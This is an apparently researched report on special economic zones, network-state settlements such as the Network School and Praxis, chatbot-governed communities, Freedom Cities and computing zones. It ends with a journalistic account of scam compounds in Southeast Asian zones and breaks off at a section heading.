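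Early reports suggested that the zone would operate under American common law, with protections like those of an embassy. That would be a remarkable delegation of power, and the two governments could not achieve it just by announcing it. The Philippine constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to agree to a treaty and bars foreigners from owning land, though they can now lease it for up to 99 years. In the country's existing economic zones, companies get tax breaks and easier permits, while Philippine courts and police keep their authority. The new zone will most likely work in a similar way, with American companies writing American law and foreign arbitration into their contracts. Those terms could cover a dispute between a chip-parts maker and its supplier, but they couldn't exempt either company from Philippine criminal or labour law.

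Filipinos also have experience of American enclaves. The United States ran large bases at Clark and Subic Bay on Luzon for most of the twentieth century and had legal authority over many offences committed inside them. In 1991 the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against a treaty to extend the American presence, and the last forces left the following year. The Philippines then turned both bases into special economic zones under its own law.

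## Network states and their first settlements

In Honduras, Dubai and Abu Dhabi, a government set aside a site and gave it special treatment, and companies and people followed. In his 2022 book *The Network State*, Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, proposes starting instead with like-minded people, who would find each other online, buy land together in many countries and eventually persuade an existing government to recognise them as a state.

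No network state project has got that far. Srinivasan's first settlement, the Network School in Malaysia, operated from a hotel for less than two years before officials closed it in July 2026. Praxis, a company with more ambitious plans, expects its members to rent 150 homes in Uruguay in 2027.

### From online community to recognition

Srinivasan calls the first stage a startup society, an online group with a founder and a "moral innovation", meaning a principle that its members think the rest of the world has got wrong. When the group can act together, for instance by bargaining with a company for its members, it becomes a network union. It then crowdfunds houses, offices or whole neighbourhoods in different places and links them online, becoming a "network archipelago". Finally, it publishes a census of its people, income and property on a blockchain, a shared database that no single member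 can secretly alter. It uses these figures to seek diplomatic recognition.

Many communities could stop before the last stage, diplomatic recognition. One of Srinivasan's examples is a society that rejects sugar, whose members can buy a building and keep sugar out of the kitchen without any government's permission. Permission is necessary for another of his examples, a society whose members take medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration hasn't approved. Recognition in his scheme is therefore partly a way to get particular rules changed, and a narrower exemption might work just as well. Próspera already offers something like that exemption, which helps explain why it became a meeting place for the movement.

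### Why buying land doesn't make a state

The usual legal test for statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

A network state might meet the requirement that a state have a permanent population. Srinivasan hopes for communities of a million people or more, and some members of the United Nations are much smaller. But most of those people would still be citizens and residents of other countries, so it would be hard to argue that they are its permanent population.

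Territory is the bigger problem. A community that buys a hotel in Malaysia owns it under Malaysian law, as any foreign company would, and Malaysia can still tax it, inspect it and arrest people there. The community would gain sovereignty over the land only if Malaysia gave it up. A state's territory can be scattered, as Indonesia's is across thousands of islands, but a network with 100 sites in 30 countries would need all 30 governments to agree to give up sovereignty over those sites.

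The government of a network state would rest on what Srinivasan calls a "social smart contract", an agreement that members sign digitally and software partly enforces. The government could expel people or freeze their tokens, but it couldn't imprison a thief.

He cares most about the fourth criterion, but recognition would achieve less than he hopes. If a small Pacific country recognised the community, the hotel would still be subject to Malaysian law. The best precedent is probably the Order of Malta, a Catholic charitable order that has diplomatic relations with more than 100 countries although it has no territory. It has embassies and issues diplomatic passports, but its hospitals follow the laws of the countries they are in. Taiwan, by contrast, has a population, a territory, a government and foreign relations, yet only about a dozen governments recognise it.

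### The Network School in Malaysia

Srinivasan opened the Network School in 2024 in Forest City, a $100 billion Chinese-built development in the state of Johor that is still largely empty. The school combined a startup incubator with communal living, classes and a gym. CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026) reports that accommodation started at about $1,500 a month and that the first group had 128 people. Later, several hundred people attended at a time.

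At the starting price, 400 guests would have paid about $7 million a year. Srinivasan had planned a 500 million ringgit (about $122 million) expansion, so most of the money would have had to come from investors or from him. He put the plan on hold in July 2026, according to CNA's *Forest City’s Network School says US$122m investment plan on hold* (2026).

Forest City has its own tax incentives as a special financial zone, but the school had no delegated powers. It was a hotel tenant with a business licence from the city council.

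The trouble began when social media users claimed that Israelis were staying at the school. Malaysia has no diplomatic relations with Israel and requires Israeli citizens to get special permission to enter. *Israeli citizen claims rock Network School in Johor's Forest City* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports the allegation that they had entered on second passports from other countries. Immigration officers inspected the school and found that its members had valid travel documents. That doesn't quite settle the matter, because an Israeli with a valid French passport could also have passed the inspection.

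Srinivasan called the allegations a "fake story by anonymous internet trolls" and demanded to see the prime minister. He wanted assurances and said Malaysia would otherwise lose his community's capital, according to Malaysiakini's *'Give us assurances or lose our capital'* (2026). Four days later, Johor's chief minister announced that the council had revoked the school's licence and ordered it to stop all activities from 22 July. He said that no investor "may be placed above the sovereignty of the country's laws", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026). Some critics had also cited Srinivasan's book as evidence that the school threatened Malaysian sovereignty.

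So a city council could close the settlement without any change to national law. Srinivasan's threat to leave had little effect on a state with much larger investors. Local business owners told CNA that the school had brought in customers, though they also thought anyone who had broken immigration law should face action. By August another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, Jeff Yew, was considering a technology campus at Forest City, according to The Business Times' *Crypto boss eyes second act for Malaysia’s US$100 billion Forest City* (2026).

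### Praxis finds land in Uruguay

Praxis is an American company run by Dryden Brown, a 30-year-old former professional surfer. It spent years looking for a site. According to Diario de Yucatán's *Quieren construir en Uruguay una ciudad del futuro* (2026), its founders rejected the Mediterranean as too close to active conflicts and considered buying Greenland, but met public opposition. In September 2026 Brown announced an agreement with +Colonia, a private development already under construction on Uruguay's coast, about an hour by ferry from Buenos Aires.

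The figures for Praxis vary greatly, mostly because they measure different things. The table's figures come from Praxis, its partners and press reports, mainly Il Post's *Il progetto per costruire una città futuristica per ricchi stranieri in Uruguay* (2026).

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 13,718 | Members that Praxis once claimed on its website |
| 4,500 | People in its online community who have said they would move, according to Praxis |
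| 150 | Homes that members are due to rent in 2027 |
| Almost $20 million | Money raised from technology investors by 2023 |
| $500 million | A credit line from Gem Digital, a cryptocurrency firm, in 2024 |
| More than $1 billion | What Brown intends to invest in the project's first years |

The first figure comes from The Nerd Reich's *Praxis*, a critical newsletter post, and nobody seems to know how many of those members are active. Pérez (2026), in *Nación” de personas con “estándares de belleza europeo-occidentales*, describes the last figure as a projection, not a commitment, and reports that the investor Peter Thiel declined to invest directly because he doubted that Praxis could carry out the project. Sam Altman's investment firm did invest. A credit line is money a company may be able to draw on later, so it shouldn't be added to what Praxis has raised. Even with two people in each,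 the 150 homes would house only 7 percent of those who say they would move.

Praxis is due to start buying land at +Colonia by the end of 2027. Until then its members will be tenants. The planned district is closer in size to an apartment complex than to a city, covering 18,000 square metres according to Caras y Caretas' *Orsi recibió a los promotores del cuestionado proyecto +Colonia*.

Its legal status is also more ordinary than its publicity suggests. Praxis calls itself the "first Neostate" and uses the phrase "an autonomous political entity". One level of membership comes with a "Steel Visa", a card that gives nobody the right to enter a country. But when local councillors questioned +Colonia's developer, Eduardo Bastitta, for more than three hours on 4 November, he denied that Praxis would get special benefits or its own rules, according to Abella's *Propietario de +Colonia defendió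 acuerdo con Praxis* (2026). A member of Uruguay's national parliament had already said that Praxis would have to obey existing law and that +Colonia would not become a gated neighbourhood, according to la diaria's *Diputado Colman dijo que Praxis deberá ajustarse a la normativa vigente* (2026).

Bastitta's account is much more likely to be right, since only Uruguay can delegate powers and there is no sign that it has. La diaria's *Orsi se reunirá con el CEO de Praxis* (2026) reports that the country's political stability, easy residence permits and tax benefits attracted Brown. Uruguay offers foreigners such benefits without a special zone.

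Relations with the host have been friendly with the president but less so locally. President Yamandú Orsi met Brown in New York in September. *Orsi se reunió con el CEO de Praxis* (la diaria, 2026) reports that councillors from Orsi's own party in Colonia then asked to meet him, saying they needed to understand the project's economic and political implications before taking a position. Opponents put up protest signs at the November hearing. Specialists interviewed in *Proyecto Praxis abre interrogantes sobre soberanía, privilegios y desarrollo tecnológico en Uruguay* (Barrios, 2026) questioned what the country would gain and wanted more information about how the community would work.

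### Pop-up cities after Zuzalu

Some people in the movement have tried temporary communities instead. In spring 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, organised Zuzalu, in which about 200 people lived together for two months at a resort in Montenegro. He paid part of the cost, according to *Meet Me in the Eternal City*, an article in The Atlantic. Buterin wanted to see what happened when a group stayed together for longer than a conference but didn't have to build anything.

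Dozens of similar "pop-up cities" followed. Vitalia brought people interested in living longer to Próspera in early 2024. The group Edge City has run month-long gatherings in Healdsburg, California; Chiang Mai, Thailand; and Argentine Patagonia. These events usually attract hundreds of people, who pay for tickets and housing, while sponsors and donors cover some of the remaining costs.

These events have the simplest dealings with their hosts because the organisers ask for almost nothing. They rent rooms, participants enter as ordinary visitors, and everyone leaves before local people have much reason to object. But because the organisers ask for so little, they can't test new laws. Participants in a pop-up can try out a diet or a way of making group decisions, but not a different tax system or a faster way to approve drugs. A pop-up also can't show whether a community would last once its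 members had children in school and disagreements about money.

### Lessons, chatbots and "superintelligence"

Srinivasan's definition of a network state includes an integrated cryptocurrency and a blockchain census, but not AI. He has since argued that many AI systems will compete, that different communities will use their own, and that cryptography will limit what any of them can do. If he is right, a network state would be one of many groups with an AI suited to its values, and it wouldn't need to develop the most powerful model.

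In the settlements, AI has mostly been something to study and use. The Network School taught its residents about AI and cryptocurrency and encouraged them to start companies, and the pop-ups have held sessions on AI safety and AI tools. This could be useful, but the same people could do it in a shared office in Singapore. One of the more original working systems from the pop-ups is Zupass, an app that isn't AI. It let Zuzalu's residents prove they belonged to the community without revealing who they were, and later events adopted it.

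Praxis says it is building an "autonomous nation" that uses superintelligence to understand its members and coordinate their goals, under a constitution and human oversight. The system would combine members' preferences, draft a proposal and carry it out. For a new neighbourhood, it might find out who would move, what each person could pay and which friends wanted to live near one another, then draw up a plan. Current AI could do much of this. But Praxis labels its demonstration an "illustrative walkthrough", and it has not shown that the system has made a real decision for the community.

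Sensay, a company that makes chatbots imitating real people, announced in 2025 that an AI council would govern Sensay Island, in the Philippine province of Palawan. A chatbot based on the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius would be president, and one based on Winston Churchill would be prime minister. Residents would submit proposals, the chatbots would debate and vote on them, and people would carry out the decisions.

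The chatbots are easy to build, but there is no sign that the Philippine government has given them any authority. If a resident refused to pay a fine they imposed, Sensay would have to go to a Philippine court like any other landlord. A model trained to write like Churchill doesn't acquire his judgement or his accountability to Parliament. Sensay chooses the underlying model and writes its instructions, so the company could in effect be the one governing.

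Ordinary states have done more than this with AI in government. Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement in September 2025, although the decree made the prime minister responsible for it. The United Arab Emirates has AI systems for drafting laws. These projects may also be partly for show, but the governments running them have real budgets and courts.

### The case for leaving, and its critics

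The best argument for network states begins with how hard it is to change a government. Someone who dislikes a law has to persuade millions of people, most of whom have never thought about it. If there were thousands of small communities, people could join one whose rules they liked and leave if it disappointed them, so badly run communities would lose members. Srinivasan has compared choosing a citizenship to choosing a gym membership, according to AB magazine. As in Romer's argument for charter cities, a failed experiment would hurt only volunteers, and others could copy a successful one.

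Srinivasan also uses Romer's example, Shenzhen. In *Ben Horowitz and Balaji Srinivasan on Netscape and Network States*, a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, he and Horowitz compare online communities to China's early economic zones, which tested new rules without applying them to the whole country. The comparison leaves out how much Shenzhen depended on Beijing.

That omission matters to the historian Quinn Slobodian, who argues in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) that special zones let wealthy people and companies escape democratic control, and that their promoters underestimate how much the zones depend on states. The Network School, for example, relied on Malaysia for roads, police, courts and visas, and had no way to replace them when the council turned against it.

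Supporters can fairly reply that dependence alone doesn't make a community worthless. Monaco relies on France for its defence and still makes its own laws. *Privatized cities are experiments in freedom, not feudalism* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that the most serious projects seek their host's consent and that nobody has to live in them. This answers the charge of secession fairly well, but it is less helpful to a community that wants rules its host dislikes, because the host can withdraw its consent.

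Buterin is more sympathetic to the idea than Slobodian, but in *What do I think about network states?* (2022) he asks whether such communities would end up serving only the wealthy. At $1,500 a month, the Network School cost about twice what a typical Malaysian employee earns. That was cheap for an American programmer used to San Francisco rents, so the school selected people less by wealth than by whether they could earn a rich-country income from a laptop. A society of such people might work well without showing much about how its rules would suit anyone else. Supporters reply that new products often start with richer customers and get cheaper. That might happen with housing, but higher demand alone doesn't make the right to live in the host country cheaper.

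Buterin also objects to the role of the founder. Srinivasan's definition requires a recognised founder because he thinks one person with a clear vision can get a community started, as in a company. Buterin accepts this at the beginning but wants power to pass to the members as the community grows. Srinivasan replies that members can always leave a bad founder. That is convincing for a hotel guest who pays by the month, but leaving would be much harder for someone who has bought a home in the community, put savings into its currency and enrolled children in its school. That person might want a vote. The relative merits of leaving and voting matter for every kind of enclave, but a network state relies unusually heavily on leaving.

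Some objections come from people who share the movement's politics. Rodriguez quotes the anarcho-capitalist economist Murray Rothbard, who told supporters of earlier projects to give up and "fight for liberty at home". In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) agree with Srinivasan's broader aim. They want blockchain communities to take over much of the work of nation states, which they describe as a technology almost 380 years old, but they question whether such communities need territory or diplomatic recognition. Dropping territory would avoid most of the conflicts with hosts, but it would also mean giving up the new cities that attract many people to the idea.

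### How much AI a scattered community could hold

A community without much territory could still own computers, so its AI capacity depends first on money. Epoch AI's estimate for the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi works out to about $38 million per megawatt, including the chips. At that price, the $20 million Praxis had raised by 2023 would buy about half a megawatt, and the $500 million credit line would buy about 13 megawatts, or a fifteenth of the two buildings' capacity. Half a megawatt would probably be enough to run good openly available models for every member of Praxis, but it would be far too little to train a leading model.

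Spreading the chips over many sites would make training harder still, as it would in Abu Dhabi, though some methods reduce the problem. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a fairly small model, with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents by having each site work alone and share its results only occasionally. The following year it trained a much larger model on a single cluster.

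One advantage of scattering is that a community with 20 equal sites would lose only 5 percent of its computing if one host closed its site, as Johor did. It could also copy its models and data to another country within hours. But the chips would be harder to move, and each site would still need a local electricity connection, permits and, in many countries, chips that the US government was willing to export. Even Hope and Ludlow accept that physical businesses depend on whoever provides such services. A data centre depends on others in much the same way as the gold mine in their example, which needs roads, security and, if it has no power plant of its own, someone to supply electricity.

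Johor is one of Southeast Asia's biggest data-centre hubs, and Google has been building an $850 million data centre near Montevideo, Uruguay. Both places could get the computing from ordinary companies that, unlike network states, weren't asking for diplomatic recognition.

Members of a network state could still have a lot of influence over AI through their jobs and shares. Praxis lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its members' employers. If enough founders, engineers and large shareholders of AI companies joined one community, they might together control far more computing power than the community could ever install at its own sites. They would have this influence wherever they lived, though.

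## Freedom Cities and computing zones in rich countries

Network states have had to rent space in countries that had no obligation to them. In the United States, some of their investors want federal land for new "Freedom Cities" that would be exempt from state law and most federal regulation. Donald Trump promised ten of these cities as a candidate in 2023, but nobody seems to have started building one.

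Other proposals are for computing zones, where a government gives data centres faster permits and power connections but keeps the existing courts, taxes and local councils. These proposals are less ambitious and much closer to what AI companies need.

### Trump's promise and the draft law

Trump promised to create freedom cities in a video on 3 March 2023, saying he would hold a national contest and award charters to the best proposals for developing federal land. PolitiFact's *Create deregulated "freedom cities" on federal land* quotes him promising "an ultra-streamlined federal regulatory framework" that would bring back manufacturing and provide affordable places to live.

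Outside groups have supplied the details. The main one is the Freedom Cities Coalition, which has close ties to Próspera and, according to The Colorado Sun (2025), the backing of Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman. Tom W. Bell, a law professor at Chapman University, wrote a draft Freedom Cities Act that supporters took around Washington in 2025. Richards (2025), writing in a Colorado activist newspaper that obtained a copy, reports that state law would no longer apply inside a city. The draft would also waive or change:

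- the federal tax code
- environmental laws, including the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the law that requires environmental reviews
- labour laws on minimum wages, overtime, workplace safety and pay on federal construction projects
- the Affordable Care Act, which regulates health insurance

Bell wants the secretaries of commerce, the Treasury and the interior to govern the cities, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* (2025). These three officials would answer to the president, whereas Próspera's residents help elect its council. States would have about as little authority over the cities as over military bases. Bell relies on the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress make rules for federal property. Andrew Mergen, who teaches environmental law at Harvard, agreed that Congress could exempt the cities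 from environmental laws, though it has never done so on this scale.

The draft favours proposals involving nuclear power, data centres, advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, defence and space. It relates to AI mainly through the data centres and their need for power. In *Freedom Cities*, Lutter (2025) proposes approving small nuclear reactors in 12 to 18 months, compared with ten years or more for some advanced designs, partly to power AI clusters. He also proposes shortening early trials of AI-based medical therapies. Suspending state law would remove any state regulation of AI inside the city, but companies would still have to follow other states' laws when selling to customers in those states.

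Lutter estimates that ten pilot cities would attract $94–99 billion in direct investment and create about 775,000 jobs, or roughly $125,000 per job. That ratio is plausible for factories and housebuilding but not for AI. At the $38 million per megawatt estimated for the first Abu Dhabi buildings, the whole sum would buy about 2.5 gigawatts of AI data centres, which would employ few people once running.

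The American Enterprise Institute's *Freedom Cities* (2025) makes a milder proposal, that private developers build new municipalities on federal land over 5 to 25 years. It focuses mainly on housing and notes that the last major new American city was Irvine, California, which incorporated in 1971.

Trump has done little to advance any version of Freedom Cities. Headley (2026), in *Despite some outside activity, Trump hasn't moved to advance 'freedom cities'*, found no current bill that mentioned the cities and no public remark about them by Trump since 2023. The Frontier Foundation, which promotes the idea, replied that drafts were circulating and that "this promise will be fulfilled." Asked about Freedom Cities and other difficult promises, a White House official said "I don't know… I'd like to" in NOTUS's *Trump Moved Aggressively to Fulfill Some Campaign Promises. Others Are Still Waiting*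 (2026). Think tanks then pressed Trump to unveil the first sites on 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday, but there is no sign that he did.

### Nevada's Innovation Zones

Nevada considered a similar transfer of power in 2021. Governor Steve Sisolak, a Democrat, backed a draft bill for "Innovation Zones", which would have let a technology company set up the equivalent of a new county. The company would have needed at least 50,000 acres of undeveloped, uninhabited land, an initial investment of $250 million, and a plan to invest another $1 billion over ten years. AI was one of the qualifying technologies, along with blockchain and robotics.

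A three-member board would have governed the zone, with power to levy taxes, set up local courts and school districts, and provide other county services. State law would still have applied, unlike in Bell's draft.

The obvious first applicant under the bill was Blockchains, a cryptocurrency company run by Jeffrey Berns that owned about 67,000 acres in Storey County, east of Reno, and had donated to Sisolak. It wanted to build a city with 15,000 homes. Berns argued that a rural county of about 4,000 people wasn't equipped to run a project of that size. The county's commissioners objected to losing control of the land, and critics asked where the water would come from. Sisolak gave up on passing the bill that spring and asked legislators to study the idea instead. Blockchains withdrew in October.

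Berns had a point about Storey County's size, but the county was already good at attracting technology companies. At its Tahoe Reno Industrial Center, the county had approved most industrial uses in advance and could issue a building permit in about a month. Tesla built a battery factory there and Switch built data centres, all under the existing county government.

### A company town under Texas law

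SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, got a friendly local government in Texas without a special law. In May 2025, residents around its launch site near Brownsville, most of them employees or their relatives, voted 212 to 6 to incorporate as the city of Starbase. A SpaceX vice-president ran unopposed for mayor.

Like other small Texas cities, Starbase can zone land, issue building permits and levy property tax. State law still applies, and federal officials license the launches. SpaceX has influence because it employs most of the voters, which is easy in a settlement of about 500 people but would be much harder in a city of several hundred thousand. Those voters could, in principle, turn against the company.

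Starbase has little to do with AI. Musk's best-known AI data centres are in and around Memphis, Tennessee, a two-century-old city.

### Faster permits under the same government

The special compute zones that the Institute for Progress wants would hold clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The argument for them depends on AI companies caring more about how soon they get electricity than about what it costs. The Institute for Progress put the cost of building a data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips at about $45,000 per chip. If the equipment lasts four years, the annual costs are:

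equipment = $45,000 ÷ 4 = $11,250
electricity ≈ 5% of $11,250 ≈ $560

If the price of power doubled, the company would pay about $560 more a year for each chip, but it would waste $11,250 on each chip that sat idle for a year waiting for a power connection.

The institute would put the zones where building is easiest, such as federal land or the sites of old coal plants, which already have heavy power equipment. But faster permits wouldn't fix the shortage of gas turbines. GE Vernova, the world's largest maker, was reportedly sold out beyond 2030. The institute therefore also wants the president to relieve shortages using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national security. Geothermal power could help in the West. The institute estimates that 5 gigawatts would take 500 sets of three wells, with each set producing 10 megawatts.

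Trump's order of July 2025 adopted part of this plan. Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) defines an AI data-centre project as one needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order also covers the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that these projects depend on. It tells agencies to find more kinds of work that can skip a full environmental review and to publish schedules for some projects. Agencies would also do a single study, covering ten years, of how common construction work affects endangered species, which should save time on each project. The Interior, Energy and Defense departments are to offer land. Agencies have to carry out the order under existing law, including environmental and labour law.

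Trump's order also revoked President Biden's order on the same subject, which had set some security requirements for AI companies, though the Institute for Progress thought them too weak. Trump's order offers companies help but requires almost none of the security that the institute wanted in return, apart from conditions on military land. Because the government has already given companies faster permits, it has less to bargain with if it later wants better protection against spies.

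The next day, the Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as sites, according to Latham & Watkins' *A Golden Age of Data Center Dominance* (2025). All four have a long history of nuclear work. A proposal in C3 News Magazine would go further by letting the department override other authorities' decisions on siting and permits on its land. That would take some power from states and counties, but far less than a Freedom City would.

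Britain's AI Growth Zones are also computing zones in this sense. In early 2025 the government named Culham, in Oxfordshire, as the first. By January 2026 it had added zones in north-east England, north Wales, south Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Developers get help with planning and grid connections, and those in some zones are due a discount on electricity from 2027. People living nearby keep the same councils, courts and members of Parliament.

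### What exists so far

| Project | Who governs | Power for AI in the plan | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Cities | Three federal secretaries, in Bell's draft | No figure | No law and no approved site |
| Nevada Innovation Zones | A new board with a county's powers | No figure | Abandoned in 2021 |
| Special compute zones | Existing governments | At least 5,000 megawatts per cluster | Proposal |
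| Energy Department sites | Existing governments | More than 100 megawatts for a standard project | Four sites chosen; the department's target was to have data centres running by the end of 2027 |
| British AI Growth Zones | Existing governments | About 500 megawatts or more per zone; 100 at Culham to begin with | Five zones named by January 2026 |

Freedom Cities have no megawatts approved, under construction or running. Announcements for the Energy Department's sites and the British zones mostly give planned capacity, so it is hard to tell how much developers are building. There is little sign yet of a large new data centre running because of either programme. Even when one opens, officials may struggle to show that it would not have been built without the zone. The Lanarkshire zone, for example, is based around a data-centre company that was already there.

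AI companies have built a great deal without special zones. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, before Trump's order, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. OpenAI and Oracle's first Stargate buildings, in Abilene, Texas, began running later that year on private land, with local tax breaks but no separate legal system. Carnegie warns that the American lead is fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming bigger obstacles, while Gulf states, including the UAE with its Abu Dhabi campus, offer developers energy and capital. If so, faster permits could matter more in the next few years than they have so far, but a new city government would not relieve a shortage of turbines or transmission lines.

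### Residents, unions and environmental groups

Many objections to Freedom Cities concern particular sites. The American Enterprise Institute has mapped sites north of Grand Junction, Colorado, that it thinks could house about 376,000 people, more than twice the population of the surrounding county. Richards argues that a city there would take water from farms and cover land where people hike and ride dirt bikes. In Deschutes County, Oregon, another candidate, the commissioners disagree. Patti Adair told Bloomberg Government that a new city could work, while Phil Chang said the area already had plenty of land but lacked pipes, roads and affordable construction workers.

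Most public land is also too far from existing communities and too prone to fire for housing, according to research reported in *Senate Republicans want to sell 3 million acres of public land* (Mohr, 2025). Palladium's *Build the Presidio Freedom City* avoids the distance problem by proposing federal parkland in San Francisco. But the Presidio covers 1,500 acres, and the Frontier Foundation expects a Freedom City to need 50,000 on average.

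Environmental groups oppose both the sale of public land and the exemptions. Bell calls the cities "small safely-contained experiments in governance" and says neighbours would have grounds to complain if pollution spread. That is little reassurance unless we know which standard would apply to a polluter exempt from the Clean Water Act.

The labour exemptions would give unions a reason to fight the draft. One of the laws on the list, the Davis–Bacon Act, requires contractors on federal construction projects to pay locally prevailing wages, and building unions have defended it for decades. These unions often support data centres because of the construction work, so the draft would antagonise potential allies. *Trump’s “Freedom Cities” Are a Devious Scam* (Anselmi, 2025) compares the cities to company towns, where the employer was often also the landlord and workers who lost their jobs could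 lose their homes too. Nick Allen of the Frontier Foundation accepts part of the comparison. He wants each city to specialise in one industry, as Detroit did in cars. Detroit is an odd model for a city without ordinary labour law, however, because its car workers built one of the strongest unions in the country.

Computing zones keep those labour laws, so most opposition is about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Supporters reply that data centres bring investment and that AI makes workers more productive. In *The Free-Market Case for Data Centers* (National Review), Travis Fisher of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that people didn't become poorer when machines took over manual labour. That may be true of the country as a whole, but it doesn't help a household whose power bill has gone up.

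Two historians make a more practical objection in *History suggests there won't be enough political will for 'freedom cities'* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They describe a farming colony that California began at Delhi in 1920 and the legislature abandoned after spending $2.5 million in four years. In the 1930s the federal government planned 100 "greenbelt towns" but built only three, where each home cost about ten times as much as a private one. In both cases political support ran out before the projects could pay off. The comparison isn't exact, because private developers would bear more of the cost of a Freedom City, but they would still need the government to maintain their exemptions for decades.

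### The outlook after the midterms

Large transfers of federal land would need an act of Congress, as would most of the exemptions in Bell's draft. Republicans lost both chambers in the November 2026 elections, which makes a Freedom Cities Act very unlikely before 2029. Trump could still put data centres on federal land, but he can't suspend the tax code or the minimum wage there by executive order.

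*Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026) reports that a dozen members of Congress want to limit or ban data centres on public lands, after ProPublica revealed that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has tens of millions of dollars invested in AI companies. Burgum called his ethics record "clean as a whistle" and said he had invested in software companies before they turned to AI. A ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, so the July 2025 order will probably remain in force.

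Land sales are a separate dispute that doesn't strictly follow party lines. The Interior Department plans to offer federal land to states, local governments and tribes, but *Trump administration plan to sell public lands draws congressional pushback* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that officials have given no details. On 3 December the Senate passed a Nevada lands bill without a recorded vote. *Senate Quietly Passes Public Land Sell-Off Scheme* (D'Angelo, 2026) explains that the bill would create a commission of four western governors to propose ways of selling federal land faster. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat who is also working on a bill to regulate data centres on public land, introduced the amended version.

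The House still has to approve the bill. The commission would then have up to three years to report, by which time Trump may have left office. The bill's Nevada provisions would provide for the sale or transfer of about 30,000 acres, less than the Frontier Foundation wants for a single Freedom City.

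## Scam compounds in Southeast Asian zones

National police and courts could enforce whatever law still applied in any Freedom City. Along the borders of Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia, the national police couldn't or wouldn't control the operators of several zones and towns, and criminal gangs turned these places into centres of online fraud and forced labour.

The gangs work from scam compounds, many of them former hotels and casinos. They lure workers with fake job adverts, confine them and make them defraud strangers online for 12 hours a day or more. *Compound Crime* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), describes barred windows, guard dogs and security cameras that point inwards. Romer's argument about consent can't apply to these workers, because they aren't free to leave.

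In a typical fraud, a worker messages strangers and spends weeks building a friendship or romance with anyone who replies. A manager then persuades the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform, which displays large profits but blocks withdrawals.

Many of the gangs started in illegal gambling, and some moved to Southeast Asia after China cracked down on domestic casinos in the 2000s. When the pandemic emptied the region's casinos in 2020, the gangs used the buildings for fraud. The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* (2026) finds that scam operations have been most common in special economic zones and other weakly governed places. However, they can also run outside a zone, and some occupy only an apartment.

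### The Golden Triangle zone in Laos

In 2007 Laos leased 39 square miles on the Mekong, where Laos, Thailand and Myanmar meet, to the Kings Romans Group for 99 years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Laos’ economic zone, a casino and illicit trade beckon* (2015). The company, run by the Chinese businessman Zhao Wei, built a large casino there. The government hoped that investment would rid the area of its reputation for drug trafficking. Kings Romans reportedly owns 80 percent of the project and Laos the rest.

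Zhao chaired the committee that rents out the zone's buildings and manages its security. The zone's "public security bureau" is a private force. Soldiers from the United Wa State Army, a Myanmar armed group under American sanctions for drug trafficking, also guarded the zone, according to GI-TOC's *Mekong Risk Monitor* (2025). A former worker told the South China Morning Post that guards tasered people who tried to go outside, and that managers sold workers who couldn't do the job.

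Lao law gives the zone less independence than this, letting zones run their own administration and business affairs only under the central government's overall management. The Ministry of Public Security has an office and officers inside the zone and has carried out raids there with Chinese police. Even so, Lao police complained in Radio Free Asia's *Lao authorities seem powerless to stop crime in Golden Triangle economic zone* that they had little power there. Amerhauser and Thill report that higher-ranking Lao officials may have imposed the limits on the police.

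The Lao state may have been less powerless than it looked. In December 2024 a provincial governor presented Zhao with a state medal and praised his gift of about $59,400 to the provincial police, according to The Diplomat (2024). By then Lao officials had acknowledged that as many as 400 illegal call centres were operating in the zone. The government was probably still in touch with Zhao, since it gave him a medal, but the gift doesn't prove that he bought protection.

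### Compounds protected by armed groups

The developers of Shwe Kokko, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, also call it a special economic zone, but a militia protects it. The project began in 2017 as a joint venture between Yatai, a company led by the Chinese businessman She Zhijiang, and a company belonging to what is now the Karen National Army. The partners advertised a $15 billion "smart city" with blockchain payments.

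The militia taxes businesses there and reportedly takes 30 percent of the profits, about $192 million a year, which implies total profits of roughly $640 million. The militia reportedly passes 10 to 50 percent of its share, or about $19 million to $96 million, to Myanmar's military. The figures are rough because the business is secretive, but they help explain why the military left Shwe Kokko alone for so long. Yatai and the militia deny allowing scams. "We only saw that they use computers," one of the militia's majors said in 2024.

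KK Park, a compound in the same border district, reportedly held thousands of workers and also depended on armed protection. In Cambodia, gangs have relied more on local elites and officials. At O'Smach, two casino resorts with suspected scam operations stand between the Cambodian and Thai passport controls, and their entrances are next to a police station. Townspeople have given escaped workers food, clothes and money, and one family helped 30 Vietnamese men in a few months.

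Whether an enclave is closed therefore depends less on its formal zone status than on who profits from it. Johor's government had little to lose when it closed the Network School, but the militia and the generals would have lost a large income if Shwe Kokko had closed.

### Estimates of money and people

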